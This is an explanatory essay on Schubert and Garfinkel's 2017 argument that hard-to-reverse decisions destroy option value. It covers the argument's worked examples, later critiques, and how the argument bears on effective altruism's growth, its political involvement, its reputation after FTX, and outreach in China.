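# "Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value": Schubert and Garfinkel's case for caution in building a young movement

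## What the 2017 post argues

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. In March 2017, two researchers at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit in Oxford, published *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, a post about the EA movement's strategy. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) argue that people who are very unsure which strategy is best often have reason to avoid or delay decisions that are hard to reverse. Similar reasoning later came up in disputes over outreach in China and over public campaigning on the risks of artificial intelligence, neither of which the post discusses.

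EA was small at the time. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *CEA’s 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017) reports that Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, began 2017 with 2,430 members, and that CEA's three main conferences that year drew just over 1,600 people. How large the movement should become was a practical question for CEA's staff of about twenty, who had described their work in CEA's *Fundraising for 2017* as helping to grow and maintain it. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017) lists a $2.5 million grant to CEA dated March 2017, the month of the post.

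Stefan Schubert, who had a doctorate in formal epistemology (the mathematical study of knowledge and belief), worked full-time on the fundamentals research team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and Ben Garfinkel was a part-time member. According to *CEA's strategic update for February 2017* (2017), the team's remit included questions about the movement's norms and strategy. By December, CEA had judged this exploratory research "somewhat useful" but not a reliable source of important new considerations, and its remaining researchers had turned to explaining existing ideas.

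Schubert and Garfinkel begin with a white cloth. Its owner can dye it black at any time, but making it white again takes much more work. They see three choices of the same shape in front of EA:

- **Becoming political.** EA had no strong tie to any party or mainstream ideology. An alliance with a party would be easy to form, and an apolitical image might then be hard to recover.
- **Growing large.** A small movement can try to grow, whereas shrinking a big one without serious damage is presumably very difficult.
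- **Giving up a reputation for integrity.** Members might decide that strict honesty, rigour and friendliness cost too much. A good reputation is easier to destroy than to build.

Schubert and Garfinkel concede in a footnote that readers may reasonably disagree about how reversible each of these is. Schubert was more specific about politics when he discussed the post in Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Stefan Schubert on why it's a bad idea to break the rules* (2018). He favoured giving governments expert advice on particular questions and was wary of broad party campaigning, but he thought campaigning might be right five years later if the movement had by then built a strong enough intellectual culture.

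### Two kinds of option value

Schubert and Garfinkel argue that a movement loses option value when it takes a hard-to-reverse step. They define option value as the expected value of having a choice available, and illustrate it with Sequoia National Park. Someone who is not sure of ever visiting may still gain from a tax that maintains the park, because she might one day want to go. For a fuller treatment they refer to a 1982 article by the economist Richard Bishop. In *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Reiling and Anderson (1980) trace the example to Burton Weisbrod in 1964. Weisbrod imagined a private owner who would close the park because he could not cover its costs, even by charging every visitor the most that visitor would pay. People who might visit later would also pay something to keep it open, but the owner cannot collect from them, so the closure may be a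 loss to society.

Economists later defined this option value more narrowly, as the largest sure payment a person would make to keep the option, minus the value she expects from using it. It is in effect a premium that people pay because they dislike risk. Graham-Tomasi notes that it can be negative as well as positive.

Quasi-option value is a different quantity. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook of cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the chapter's example, owners can preserve a forest or clear it for farming. They know what the crops will be worth, but they will learn only later whether the forest holds something valuable, such as useful genetic material. Preserving the forest throughout is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it does not, while clearing it late is worth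 140 in either case. If the owners must decide today, they have to pick one policy for both cases, but if they wait, they can preserve the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad one.

The practical advice in the 2017 post rests mostly on quasi-option value, the gain from being able to learn more before deciding, although Schubert and Garfinkel do not use the term. Their park example belongs to an older tradition, which treats option value as a premium that only risk-averse people would pay. They observe that the standard view within EA seems to be that altruists should not be risk-averse, and such a premium gives readers who hold that view no reason to wait. The gain from learning does give them a reason, as Fisher and Krutilla (1983) show in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* for a decision-maker who maximises expected benefits over two periods. Choosing after learning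 the facts is never worse on average than choosing before, because someone who chooses early must take the same action whatever the facts turn out to be. In their model, fully developing a wilderness in the first period is therefore less likely to be the best choice when more information is expected.

Their proof assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Krutilla think this is plausible for wild species, whose useful properties are discovered through research and not by clearing their habitat. They add that where people can learn only by acting, some irreversible development may be worthwhile for what it teaches, even if it turns out to have been a mistake. It is less clear which of these cases applies to a movement's choices. Nobody can study EA as a mass movement before it becomes one, but there are records of other movements that grew large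 or joined parties.

The theory also doesn't imply that the gain is big. The few estimates that the OECD reviews differ. For tropical forests in Costa Rica, uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement.

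### Reversibility, with numbers

To apply the idea to a movement, Schubert and Garfinkel define the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as one divided by the direct cost of returning to A. If return is impossible, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero. The direct cost of a switch covers the switch itself, not the benefits given up by abandoning the old strategy. For a movement that decides to grow, it includes the time and money spent on outreach and the loss of members whom the growth alienates. For a developed Sequoia park returning to nature, it includes demolishing buildings, replanting trees and importing animals, but not the lost taxes from displaced businesses.

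If becoming political is easy and becoming apolitical again is very hard, an apolitical movement has more options. It can still take most opportunities open to political movements, such as a partnership with an influential activist group, because it can become political when one arises. A political movement doesn't have the same access to opportunities open to apolitical ones, such as recruiting from across the political spectrum.

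A strategy's core expected value is its expected value if one never switches out of it. The post contains no numerical example, but a simple one is a new strategy worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, relative to keeping the current strategy.

| Course of action | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put for good | none | 0 |
| Adopt, with no way back | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
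| Adopt, learn the truth at once, return at a cost of 3 if it is bad | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 | 4.8 |
| Learn the truth first at no cost, adopt only if it is good | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Adopting the strategy irreversibly has an expected value of 2, which is better than never adopting it. Being able to switch back raises this to 4.8. Each additional unit lost by switching back lowers the expected value by 0.4, until at a loss of 10 there is no reason to switch back and the strategy might as well be irreversible. Learning before deciding yields an expected value of 6, and the quasi-option value is the difference of 4 between this and the best choice made without learning.

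Changing the inputs shows two limits that Schubert and Garfinkel state. They write that a large core expected value "can obviously trump" concerns about reversibility. If success were worth 100 instead of 10, irreversible adoption would be worth 56 and learning first 60. The gain from waiting would still be 4, but it would fall from twice the value of acting now to about 7% of it. A modest loss of benefit from acting later, here set at zero, would cancel that gain.

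They also hold that reversibility is worthless to people who cannot learn anything. A movement that never finds out whether its strategy is good or bad has no reason to reverse it, however easy that would be, so the value stays at 2. The OECD likewise concludes that waiting gains nothing where ignorance cannot be resolved. People who are already certain get nothing from reversibility either. The case for caution therefore applies between these extremes, under what Schubert and Garfinkel call moderate uncertainty. They take this to be the most common situation but offer no evidence about how common it is.

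### The thirteen considerations

Most of the post is a checklist of five fundamental considerations and eight secondary ones, a division Schubert and Garfinkel call quite rough. They advise looking first at the three quantities just defined, which are core expected value, reversibility and direct cost. The other two fundamental considerations are uncertainty about core expected value and uncertainty about reversibility and direct cost. If uncertainty about core expected value can shrink after the movement adopts a strategy, being able to reverse the strategy is useful. If it can shrink beforehand, delay is useful. Reversibility can also be very hard to estimate. For instance, members may not know how permanent the damage from dropping norms of integrity would be. A movement may do well to wait for a firmer estimate before adopting a strategy it only suspects is irreversible.

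Schubert and Garfinkel give three secondary reasons to think that the uncertainty is larger than it looks. The most original is their claim that the options that are hardest to undo also tend to be the ones a movement understands least. Once a movement has taken an irreversible step, it no longer has to decide whether to take it, so the irreversible steps still under discussion are mostly ones it has never tried. People usually know less about strategies they have not tried. Schubert and Garfinkel admit an exception in a footnote, since someone thinking of leaving a lucrative career for academia can learn a good deal from other people's careers. The exception could be a wide one, because EA can likewise look at what happened to other movements.

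Side effects on other decisions also add to the uncertainty. For example, growth might change the advantages and drawbacks of becoming political in ways that nobody can predict. Schubert and Garfinkel treat this as a reason not to take several hard-to-reverse steps at once. Overconfidence leads people to underrate this uncertainty. They picture a few specific futures and mistake them for the full range, so they undercount the options that a decision removes.

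Three more considerations affect how much open options are worth to this movement. A movement that lasts for decades will meet many opportunities, some of them available only to a certain kind of movement, such as one with a reputation for honesty. If EA is short-lived, or the best opportunities are fleeting, options matter little. EA is also cause-neutral, meaning that its members try to compare all causes impartially and will move to a better one if they find it. Schubert and Garfinkel think it "not implausible" that most of the movement's expected value comes from this freedom to switch causes, and a partisan reputation would restrict it, for example by making it harder to promote civility between parties. For those who accept risk aversion, it is another reason to favour reversible choices.

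The constructive suggestion on the list is to do research and small-scale tests. The less reversible a decision is, the more resources it is worth putting into investigating it beforehand. In practice, this is how to move from the second row of the table towards the fourth, although real tests use resources and give imperfect answers.

The last consideration, the unilateralist's curse, concerns who gets to decide. When any one member of a group can act for all, as when any guest can reveal a surprise party, the most optimistic member decides, so the group takes harmful actions too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this happens even when every member wants the common good. If an action is harmful and each member has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, a lone decision-maker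 will take it 10% of the time, but a group of ten will take it 65% of the time, because only one member needs to be mistaken.

Schubert and Garfinkel do not apply the unilateralist's curse to all their examples. One organisation probably cannot make the movement large if the others resist. Norms of honesty are more vulnerable because a small group can damage the reputation everyone shares, and the difficulty of reversing that damage makes the curse worse. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Schubert and Wiblin explain that a person who exaggerates to win donations gains the same amount whether the community has ten members or a hundred, but the loss of trust affects ten times as many people in the larger one.

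Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a remedy, a principle of conformity under which members deliberate together or defer to the group before acting alone. But *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that the principle's proponents concede that the historical record does not clearly support it.

### Where movements end up

The post closes with a prediction about social movements in general. Suppose a movement repeatedly gets the chance to take a hard-to-reverse step, and the probability that it does so in any period never drops below some fixed floor, however low. If the movement lasts long enough, it will almost certainly take the step. With a floor of *p* a year, the chance that it has not taken the step after *n* years is at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. At a constant 2% a year, 64% of movements would have taken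 the step after 50 years and 87% after 100. Schubert and Garfinkel infer that most movements that can become large, political or lax about honesty may be expected to do so, and that EA will too by default.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the premises, and the authors cite no data on actual movements. The most important premise is that the yearly chance of taking the step never falls below some floor. If the chance starts at 2% and halves every year, as it might in a movement whose norms become more fixed with age, only about 4% of movements ever take the step. The argument also treats the step as final, although the authors define reversibility as a matter of degree. If the yearly chance stays at 2% but 0.5% of the movements that have taken the step return each year, the long-run share is 80% rather than 100%, and after 50 years it is only 57%.

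Schubert and Garfinkel acknowledge in a footnote that movements also end, with Keynes's quip that in the long run we are all dead. If movements each year have a 2% chance of dissolving and a 2% chance of taking the step, only about half take it before they dissolve.

The yearly chance is partly under the members' control and depends on earlier decisions. If each organisation has a 0.2% chance a year of wrecking the movement's reputation for honesty, the combined yearly chance is about 2% with ten organisations and 18% with a hundred. In that case growth, one of the three steps in the post, would make another likely to happen sooner. Schubert and Garfinkel ask EA's members to work out case by case whether each end state is desirable, and to find ways of avoiding the ones they reject. They do not conclude that EA must stay small, apolitical or scrupulous regardless of the consequences.

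## Objections to the general argument

Schubert and Garfinkel also posted their text on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where several readers complained that it was too obviously true. One commenter worried about the effort that goes into "creating content that nobody really disagrees with". The commenter thought EA produces too much armchair writing of this kind, because it is easy and wins approval, and too little bold empirical work. Another reader, Ryan Carey, called the title "pretty tautological". He wanted people to propose concrete projects, review the empirical literature and analyse what new technologies can do. In his experience, people planning a project want to know about similar past projects and have little use for general philosophical pieces.

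A commenter, Owen, replied that such abstract writing brings newcomers up to date and gives others a basis for large advances later. Someone else added that game theory had also begun as abstract work. Carey responded by citing the Gittins index, a 1979 rule for deciding when to keep trying options and when to settle on one. Much of its benefit came decades later, and he thought EA should discount such distant benefits heavily, partly because human-level AI might arrive first. His opponent pointed out that wanting more empirical research is no reason to think a particular piece of theory useless.

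Carey is right that the title is a tautology, because a step that nobody can undo removes later choices, along with whatever those choices were worth. But *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* also makes claims that evidence could refute, such as that the options hardest to undo are usually the ones a movement knows least about, or that a large movement can hardly shrink without serious damage. A review of how earlier movements grew, shrank or joined parties, which is close to what Carey was asking for, would have strengthened the post more than further definitions.

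The warning about politics was less obvious to its first readers. One commenter called it timely and controversial, because well-known members had worked hard for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and against Brexit, and outsiders might not distinguish their private efforts from EA's. Another thought the warning too broad. This commenter wrote that reversibility is a reason to avoid taking sides on EU membership or backing a party, but not to avoid causes that arouse little conflict, such as better forecasting in government or better measures for setting priorities in health care. The objection narrows what counts as "political" but leaves the argument intact, since the harm that Schubert and Garfinkel describe comes from being identified with one side. But issues that arouse little conflict now can become contentious later. New health measures, for example, change which patients get treatment,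 and those who lose out may object.

A Dutch organiser, apparently Remmelt Ellen, complained that he had found almost no guidance on building a movement. He had therefore started by trying to produce as many participants, donations and pledges as possible, as soon as possible, which pointed towards emotional marketing and, if he could manage it, television. He said he was exaggerating slightly, but he had met other organisers who thought similarly. National groups had just started in Flanders, France, Australia and the Netherlands, and he counted 313 local groups, some of them inactive. He asked CEA's researchers to offer organisers short calls. Schubert and Garfinkel had doubted that one organisation could make the movement large, but Ellen's account suggests that it could instead grow through hundreds of organisers each pursuing growth locally, without anyone deciding for the movement as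 a whole.

A commenter also challenged the assumption that reversibility is an advantage, observing that people who can easily change course may also abandon a strategy that is working. In the simple theory this cannot happen, because a rational decision-maker ignores options not worth using. But real movements change leaders and lose patience, and some strategies work only if outsiders believe they will last. A reputation for honesty, for example, is worth more when members could not easily drop the norms behind it.

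### The cost of waiting

Almost six years later, Michael Aird raised different problems in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, which he posted on the EA Forum as MichaelA (2023). He examined the argument, which he often heard and sometimes used himself, that people should hold off on an action, even if it looks good now, because it is irreversible and will still be available later. His examples include introducing a cause to a new audience and publicly discussing an issue that might become partisan. He thinks the argument often has some merit but is usually oversimplified.

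Aird treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends partly on whether effects fade by themselves. Suppose campaigners make an issue more salient to politicians and officials, thinking this is about 60% likely to be good, 20% likely to be neutral and 20% likely to be bad. Later they conclude that it was bad, and stop. Other priorities may then push the issue back down the agenda. Or the issue may stay prominent, but increasingly because it would have become prominent anyway, so the campaigners' own effect shrinks. They could also try to undo the effect, for example by telling the academics they had persuaded why they changed their minds. Aird expects this to matter less than fading, because the methods he could think of either achieved little or required something like misleading people.

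Schubert and Garfinkel's definition of reversibility counts only the direct cost of returning, so it ignores harm that fades on its own. If no amount of money could make officials forget an issue, reversibility on this definition is zero, even if most of them will have forgotten it in two years. Counting this fading can make a large difference. Suppose that in the earlier numerical example members learn at once that the strategy is bad, stop, and lose a total of 3 before the harm fades. Adopting the strategy is then worth 4.8 rather than 2, the same as if they had paid 3 to return.

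Keeping open the choice of whether to campaign is worth less if events would soon catch up with the campaign anyway. If officials were going to take up the issue in three years regardless, the campaign would bring only three years of harm or benefit, so less is at stake whether the campaigners are right or wrong.

Aird next argues that the option people keep by waiting is rarely the same as the one they have now. If they postpone building a research field, its members will have fewer working years before the problem is solved or disaster strikes. If they postpone explaining an issue to officials, fewer chances to change policy will remain, and sometimes they will have missed the only one that mattered.

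Waiting can be better than acting only if people expect to know more later or expect conditions to improve. Aird thinks people can usually expect to know more later, though how much more varies greatly from case to case. He doubts that conditions will improve, because actions worth taking usually lose value with delay.

He drafted all this before rereading the 2017 post, then conceded that the post already contains his points and is more useful than his own piece. He is criticizing people who repeat the argument without these qualifications, although he suspects that in many cases adding them would not change the decision. He concedes a little too much, because Schubert and Garfinkel mention only briefly, under the heading of time horizons, that options matter less if the best opportunities are fleeting. Their thirteen considerations do not include the losses from delay, so a reader could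 work through all of them without estimating those losses.

Both sides of the trade-off fit into the numerical example. Suppose that waiting reveals the truth about the strategy with probability *q* and loses a fraction *d* of its value. If members learn the truth, they adopt the strategy only if it is good, which is worth 6 on average. If they learn nothing, they adopt it anyway and get 2. Waiting is therefore worth

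(1 − *d*)(6*q* + 2(1 − *q*)) = (1 − *d*)(2 + 4*q*),

against 2 for acting now with no way back. Waiting wins when *d* is below 2*q*/(1 + 2*q*). The last column below gives the corresponding limit if members can return from a bad strategy at a cost of 3, whether they adopt it now or later.

| Chance of learning the truth by waiting (*q*) | Waiting wins if the loss (*d*) is below: no way back | Waiting wins if the loss (*d*) is below: return costs 3 |
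|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 2% |
| 0 | never | never |

If the step is irreversible and waiting is sure to settle the question, members should accept a loss of up to two-thirds of the value to wait. If waiting has only an even chance of settling it, they should accept up to half. If they will learn nothing by waiting, they should accept no loss, however irreversible the step. If they can return for 3, the tolerable loss falls to a fifth or less, so it matters a lot whether people have judged reversibility correctly.

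*d* includes the risk of missing a window. If there is a 30% chance that the opportunity disappears, and a 20% loss if it doesn't, *d* is 44%. If conditions improve with time, *d* is negative, and waiting can be better than acting now even if nobody learns anything.

Aird's own odds give less reason for patience, because the more likely an action is to be good, the less there is to gain from checking first. He assigns no payoffs, but if a good outcome is worth +10, a neutral one 0 and a bad one −10, acting at once is worth 4 and learning first is worth 6. Waiting is then better only if it loses less than a third of the value when *q* is 1, or less than a fifth when *q* is 0.5.

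Neither Aird nor Schubert and Garfinkel estimate *q* or *d* for a real decision, and estimates of either would often be guesses. Even so, under the formula, someone who urges delay has to show that a step is hard to undo, name something they expect to find out, and say roughly when. A small trial, which Aird mentions in a footnote and Schubert and Garfinkel also recommend, is one way to raise *q* without giving up all the benefit in the meantime.

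### Size, politics and reputation since 2017

EA has since had some experience of all three changes that Schubert and Garfinkel used as examples. Its growth is the easiest to measure. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* estimated that EA had about 2,315 highly engaged members. According to figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism, applications to EA Global, the movement's main conference series, then rose steeply and fell again.

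| Year | Conferences | Applicants | Applicants per conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 1,414 | 707 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1,768 | 1,768 |
| 2022 | 3 | 5,988 | 1,996 |
| 2023 | 3 | 4,036 | 1,345 |
| 2024 | 3 | 3,460 | 1,153 |

Applications fell by 42% in two years, though they stayed well above the 2019 level. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) blamed reduced travel support, general trends in community building and limited marketing. The fall was partly deliberate, because CEA had decided not to prioritise growth in 2024, as its *Stewardship* explains, and its events team was cutting costs. The average cost per attendee was about $1,600 in 2024, down from $2,000 the year before, according to CEA's *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*. Attendees rated the cheaper conferences slightly higher, although they made slightly fewer new connections.

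The contraction did not last either. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20–25% more people took part in CEA's programmes in 2025 than in 2024, at every level of involvement CEA tracks. The number of unique attendees at EA Global rose from 2,294 to 2,943, while CEA's comparable spending rose by 0.4%. CEA is aiming for slower growth of 10–15% in 2026 because staff want to prepare their programmes before expanding them faster.

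At this scale, growth has been more reversible than Schubert and Garfinkel presumed. Much of the reversal looks like the fading Aird described, since fewer people came when CEA spent less on attracting them. But conferences are among the easiest things to shrink, and we can't tell from attendance figures whether rapid growth changed the movement's culture or whether the people who left were the ones it most needed. EA has also never become large in the sense that worried Schubert and Garfinkel. CEA's broadest count for 2025, which includes people who looked at three pages of its website, is 58,000, so we can't tell from these numbers what it would take to shrink a mass movement.

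Carrick Flynn's run in the May 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon tested effective altruism's move into politics. The Economist's *America's costliest House race and the ideology that made it so* described the campaign as a drive to take effective altruism to Washington, and said that Flynn and his main backer, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, both lived by the movement's principles. Bankman-Fried's political action committee spent $11.4 million on Flynn, which Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) calls a record for a single committee backing a candidate in a House primary. Flynn came second with 19% of the vote, against 38% for Andrea Salinas, according to *Candidate supported by Bankman-Fried-linked PAC loses Oregon primary* (2022).

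The campaign caused resentment within the party. When a committee linked to Nancy Pelosi also backed Flynn, Salinas said it felt like "a huge slap in the face" (Axios, *Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary*, 2022). She won the seat, so at least one member of Congress had reason to resent the episode.

It is impossible to judge whether this step was reversible, because it is not clear that EA took it. The movement formed no alliance with the Democrats. One donor and one candidate ran a campaign that journalists identified with EA, and it ended when Flynn conceded. Finding out whether EA's apolitical image survived would require surveys of how officials and voters saw its politics before and after 2022, since election results don't measure this. The episode does suggest that Schubert and Garfinkel underrated one danger. They considered norms of honesty the most exposed to unilateral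 action, but a single rich member was able to associate the movement with a party primary without the other members' agreement.

Six months later Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. The case tests Schubert and Garfinkel's claim that a good reputation is easier to destroy than to build, although EA had not chosen to relax its standards of honesty, which was the decision they described.

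Members' first reactions suggested little lasting damage. *Nerds and cool kids*, an article on the movement after the FTX scandal, cites a Rethink Priorities survey from the end of 2022 in which 84% of respondents still expected to be involved in three years. Those intentions were probably a poor guide to what followed. A year later, another Rethink Priorities survey, by Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, found that satisfaction with the community had declined. In *Building sustainable momentum*, Zach and Oscar, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, write that downward spirals after FTX had posed "a potentially existential risk to EA's future".

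Zach and Oscar say the worst is over and morale has improved. Research by Rethink Priorities in early 2025 suggested that people who know of EA mostly view it favourably, about as much as in the previous year. Both years came after the collapse, so the comparison shows that EA's reputation has stopped falling, but not that it has returned to its earlier level. Repair has also been slow. CEA wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 and had three, partly because the perceived damage made some candidates nervous. Zach and Oscar doubt that their own work had measurably changed public opinion by then, but think time might have. This fits Aird's expectation that time does more than active repair to reduce the damage. It also fits the 2017 warning, since FTX collapsed within days and CEA was still working on the consequences three years later.

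The three changes were connected. Bankman-Fried paid for the venture into politics, and his downfall damaged the movement's reputation just before applications to its conferences began to fall. EA's history therefore supports Schubert and Garfinkel's advice against taking several hard-to-reverse steps at once better than it supports their guess that growth is hard to undo.

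## The dispute over outreach in China

A year after Schubert and Garfinkel's post, Benjamin Todd advised against promoting EA widely in China for similar reasons. Todd had co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He had lived in China for almost a year and spoke conversational Chinese. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Todd (2018) argued that most translation should wait, and should wait longest where language, culture and politics differ most from the West. He guessed that French was relatively safe and that Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic were the least safe.

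A month earlier his organisation, 80,000 Hours, had published *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a career guide by Todd and Brian Tse. One section explains why they did not want to do "outreach" in China. They objected to building a broad-based EA community there, but they ranked China next after the US and UK in shaping advanced AI, and wanted at least ten EA members to have spent three years living there or studying the relevant topics.

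Neither text cites Schubert and Garfinkel, and Todd's post is not among the Forum posts listed as linking to *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*. Both texts make the same argument as the 2017 post, that it is better to delay a hard-to-reverse step while there is more to learn, but there is no sign that Todd and Tse took it from there.

### Messages that stick

Todd's main evidence came from his own organisation, 80,000 Hours. Early promoters of its ideas had talked to the press about earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. In 2018 many people still thought this was what 80,000 Hours was about, although its staff had repeatedly said that earning to give was typically not the best option. Todd calls this lock-in. Articles and websites stay online and first impressions are hard to change, so a wrong message can harm years of later work.

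In China he saw a further danger from censorship and a one-party state that is often wary of grassroots groups. 80,000 Hours warns that if the authorities blacklist an organisation, it is "a nearly irreversible setback". This is a stronger case than earning to give, because a public misunderstanding may fade and a movement can work to correct it, but only the government can lift a ban. The guide doesn't estimate how likely a ban is.

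An organiser from the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked in Germany and Switzerland, strongly agreed with Todd and described lock-in in those countries. German speakers could read *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to EA, and a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, but much of the more advanced material existed only in English. The organiser found it hard to correct the impressions that EA is only about donating to charity and that it puts Singer's philosophy into practice. Many media articles quoted Singer's views on infanticide.

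The early translations may have been only part of the cause. The same organiser said members usually explained EA well in interviews, but journalists kept steering them back to donations. Better first translations would not have stopped that. Another commenter considered the German-speaking movement the most successful outside the English-speaking world, so any lock-in did not stop it from growing.

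Todd argued in the comments that countries without existing materials had the chance of a fresh start, which English-speaking countries had lost. David Moss, who had helped to write an assessment of EA's local groups, doubted that lock-in affects small groups as much as the general public. Someone who has read an outdated book can still change her mind in discussion. Moss also pointed out that the next version of EA's message would need revising a few years later. If so, organisers who wait would get a somewhat better text rather than a final one, and they have to weigh that improvement against several years of delay.

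### Translating for whom?

The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, shows how easily a translation can go wrong. Todd reports that its word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and that the name sounded foreign and resembled that of a political ideology, which the government might dislike. One possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game.

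The content also needed changing. Many English materials promoted donations to charities in Africa, but international giving was much rarer in China, and the government had banned foreign non-profits from raising funds there. Todd suggested that Chinese writers might quote Mozi rather than Singer. Mozi, writing around 400 BC, advocated concern for all people. Todd also thought the existing books were out of date. *Doing Good Better* focused on charity and global health, whereas he now considered careers, policy and global catastrophic risks more important.

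Moss replied that most of this was an argument against mass outreach, not translation. If a book was outdated, he argued, that was a reason to translate a newer one. He added that people worried about distortion should perhaps prefer translations to new texts by local writers, who might stray further from the original ideas. Todd said that in practice people who translated materials also shared them widely. Moss knew several leaders of small groups who wanted texts only for their own members, and he thought basic translations were probably better for them than struggling through English or having nothing to read.

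Todd's reply depends on how people behave, and the two men had met different organisers. But Moss's distinction matters for the option-value argument, because a group can withdraw a text it has given to twenty people much more easily than one it has put on a public website. A Chinese reader who broadly agreed with Todd also thought a few professionally translated core texts would be useful, but expected the first members to be students at elite universities and urban professionals who could read English anyway.

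### Complex ideas in the mass media

Todd also thought mass outreach suited EA badly in any language. He referred to a model that CEA had adopted in 2017, which Vaughan (2017) sets out in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. Fidelity means how accurately an idea is passed on. Vaughan begins with the party game in which a message whispered down a line of players comes out garbled. He rates a means of communication by how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can treat them, how much feedback the speaker gets, and whether the setting helps people change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four criteria, while a long personal conversation does well.

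Vaughan also uses the example of earning to give. MacAskill published a 15-page paper on it in a philosophy journal, while a newspaper headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan grants that newspaper articles like this reached vastly more people. But he worries that they made people aware of EA without making them like it, which could win some followers quickly but reduce the number who might ever join.

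This is only partly an argument for waiting. If newspapers always oversimplify complex ideas, a movement gains nothing by approaching them later and should always use other means. Waiting helps only if members expect to find simpler wording or better spokespeople in the meantime.

Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, objected that CEA had in effect turned the model into policy for the whole movement with only general anecdotes as evidence. Arepo argued that nobody had shown that a few people doing almost exactly what EA recommends achieve more than many people doing something roughly similar. The animal rights movement grew out of an altered version of Singer's argument for animal welfare, and Arepo thinks it has done animals a lot of good.

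Arepo also argued that avoiding journalists leaves the coverage to critics. When a reporter from The Economist wanted to visit a hotel in Blackpool that housed EA members, the organisers took a friend's advice and turned him away at the door. His article ended with a neighbour's complaint about noise. Arepo added that if only a few approved people speak for EA, its reputation depends on them, and one of those few had been Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange had collapsed the month before Arepo wrote.

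A commenter, Habryka, defended the caution, saying that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community in the previous ten years regretted it because journalists had twisted their words. John Maxwell replied that a bad article after an interview does not show that the interview made the article worse, since the reporter might have written something worse without one. Half joking, he suggested deciding each interview request by coin toss and comparing the results. Neither side had this kind of evidence, so Arepo was right that the policy lacked an empirical basis, but so far that is a reason to test the policy rather than drop it.

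### From personal contacts to publication

Todd did not want organisers to sit and wait. He proposed that they build a local movement from scratch, and asked what MacAskill would have written if he had been Chinese. The work would go in stages:

1. Organisers talk to friends, to existing EA members who speak the language, and to the contacts of both, and they hold small events.
2. They look for more people through lectures and discussion groups aimed at especially promising audiences.
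3. Once the community has around 100 people, they start writing materials and try them out on people they already know.
4. After a lot of testing they publish, beginning with books and podcasts rather than short articles.

These stages resemble the small-scale tests that Schubert and Garfinkel recommend, and they bring some benefit straight away. Todd gives the example of a member who puts in ten times the usual effort and works ten times as effectively, and so has a hundred times the impact.

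Finding the first members without any publicity is difficult. Todd pointed to a survey in which personal referral was the most common way into EA and the media played a comparatively small part. A commenter suspected that few people had come through the media because the media had hardly covered EA for some years. Another compared outreach to advertising, which makes people a little more receptive later without their noticing. The survey can't rule out either explanation.

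The founder of the Czech group, whom Todd addresses as Jan, thought his experience showed that delaying outreach in a new country may not be worthwhile. He suggested that organisers there could combine very short messages in the mass media with a few translated articles, and convey much more at conferences. Personal contact with the core of the movement was expensive for people like him. On his academic salary alone, attending a conference in Oxford would have cost more than a month's disposable income, even with a large discount. He also thought that people in the core unconsciously judged newcomers by their English and gave less weight to universities outside the US and UK.

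Jan's main objection was that the people able to adapt EA to a new culture might lose interest if told to keep building connections, since they could also do research, found companies or move abroad. He thought more waiting in the Czech case could plausibly have led to no working group, or to someone else founding a worse one. He worried that Todd's post would discourage the people best placed to prevent bad local movements. This is a serious problem for any advice of this kind, because careful people are the most likely to follow it, and less careful people may then go first.

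He also thought groups in new countries might develop better versions of EA, which could spread back to the core. He suggested starting in smaller countries, where organisers could gain experience and mistakes would do limited damage. Another commenter proposed using Taiwan to test a less patient strategy for China.

Todd answered that the Czechs had largely followed his approach, because they had started with a core of native speakers who already knew EA, including a former head of the Harvard group. He asked how accurately the press had portrayed EA, how well new members understood it, and whether the group had put off anyone important. Jan said that the coverage had been reasonably good with one exception and that the most engaged members understood EA best, but he did not want to discuss in public whether the group had put anyone off. Todd acknowledged that support for local groups was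 poor, but saw this as another reason to go slowly. He would pay for one or two full-time organisers in a few chosen places and keep public activity elsewhere to a minimum.

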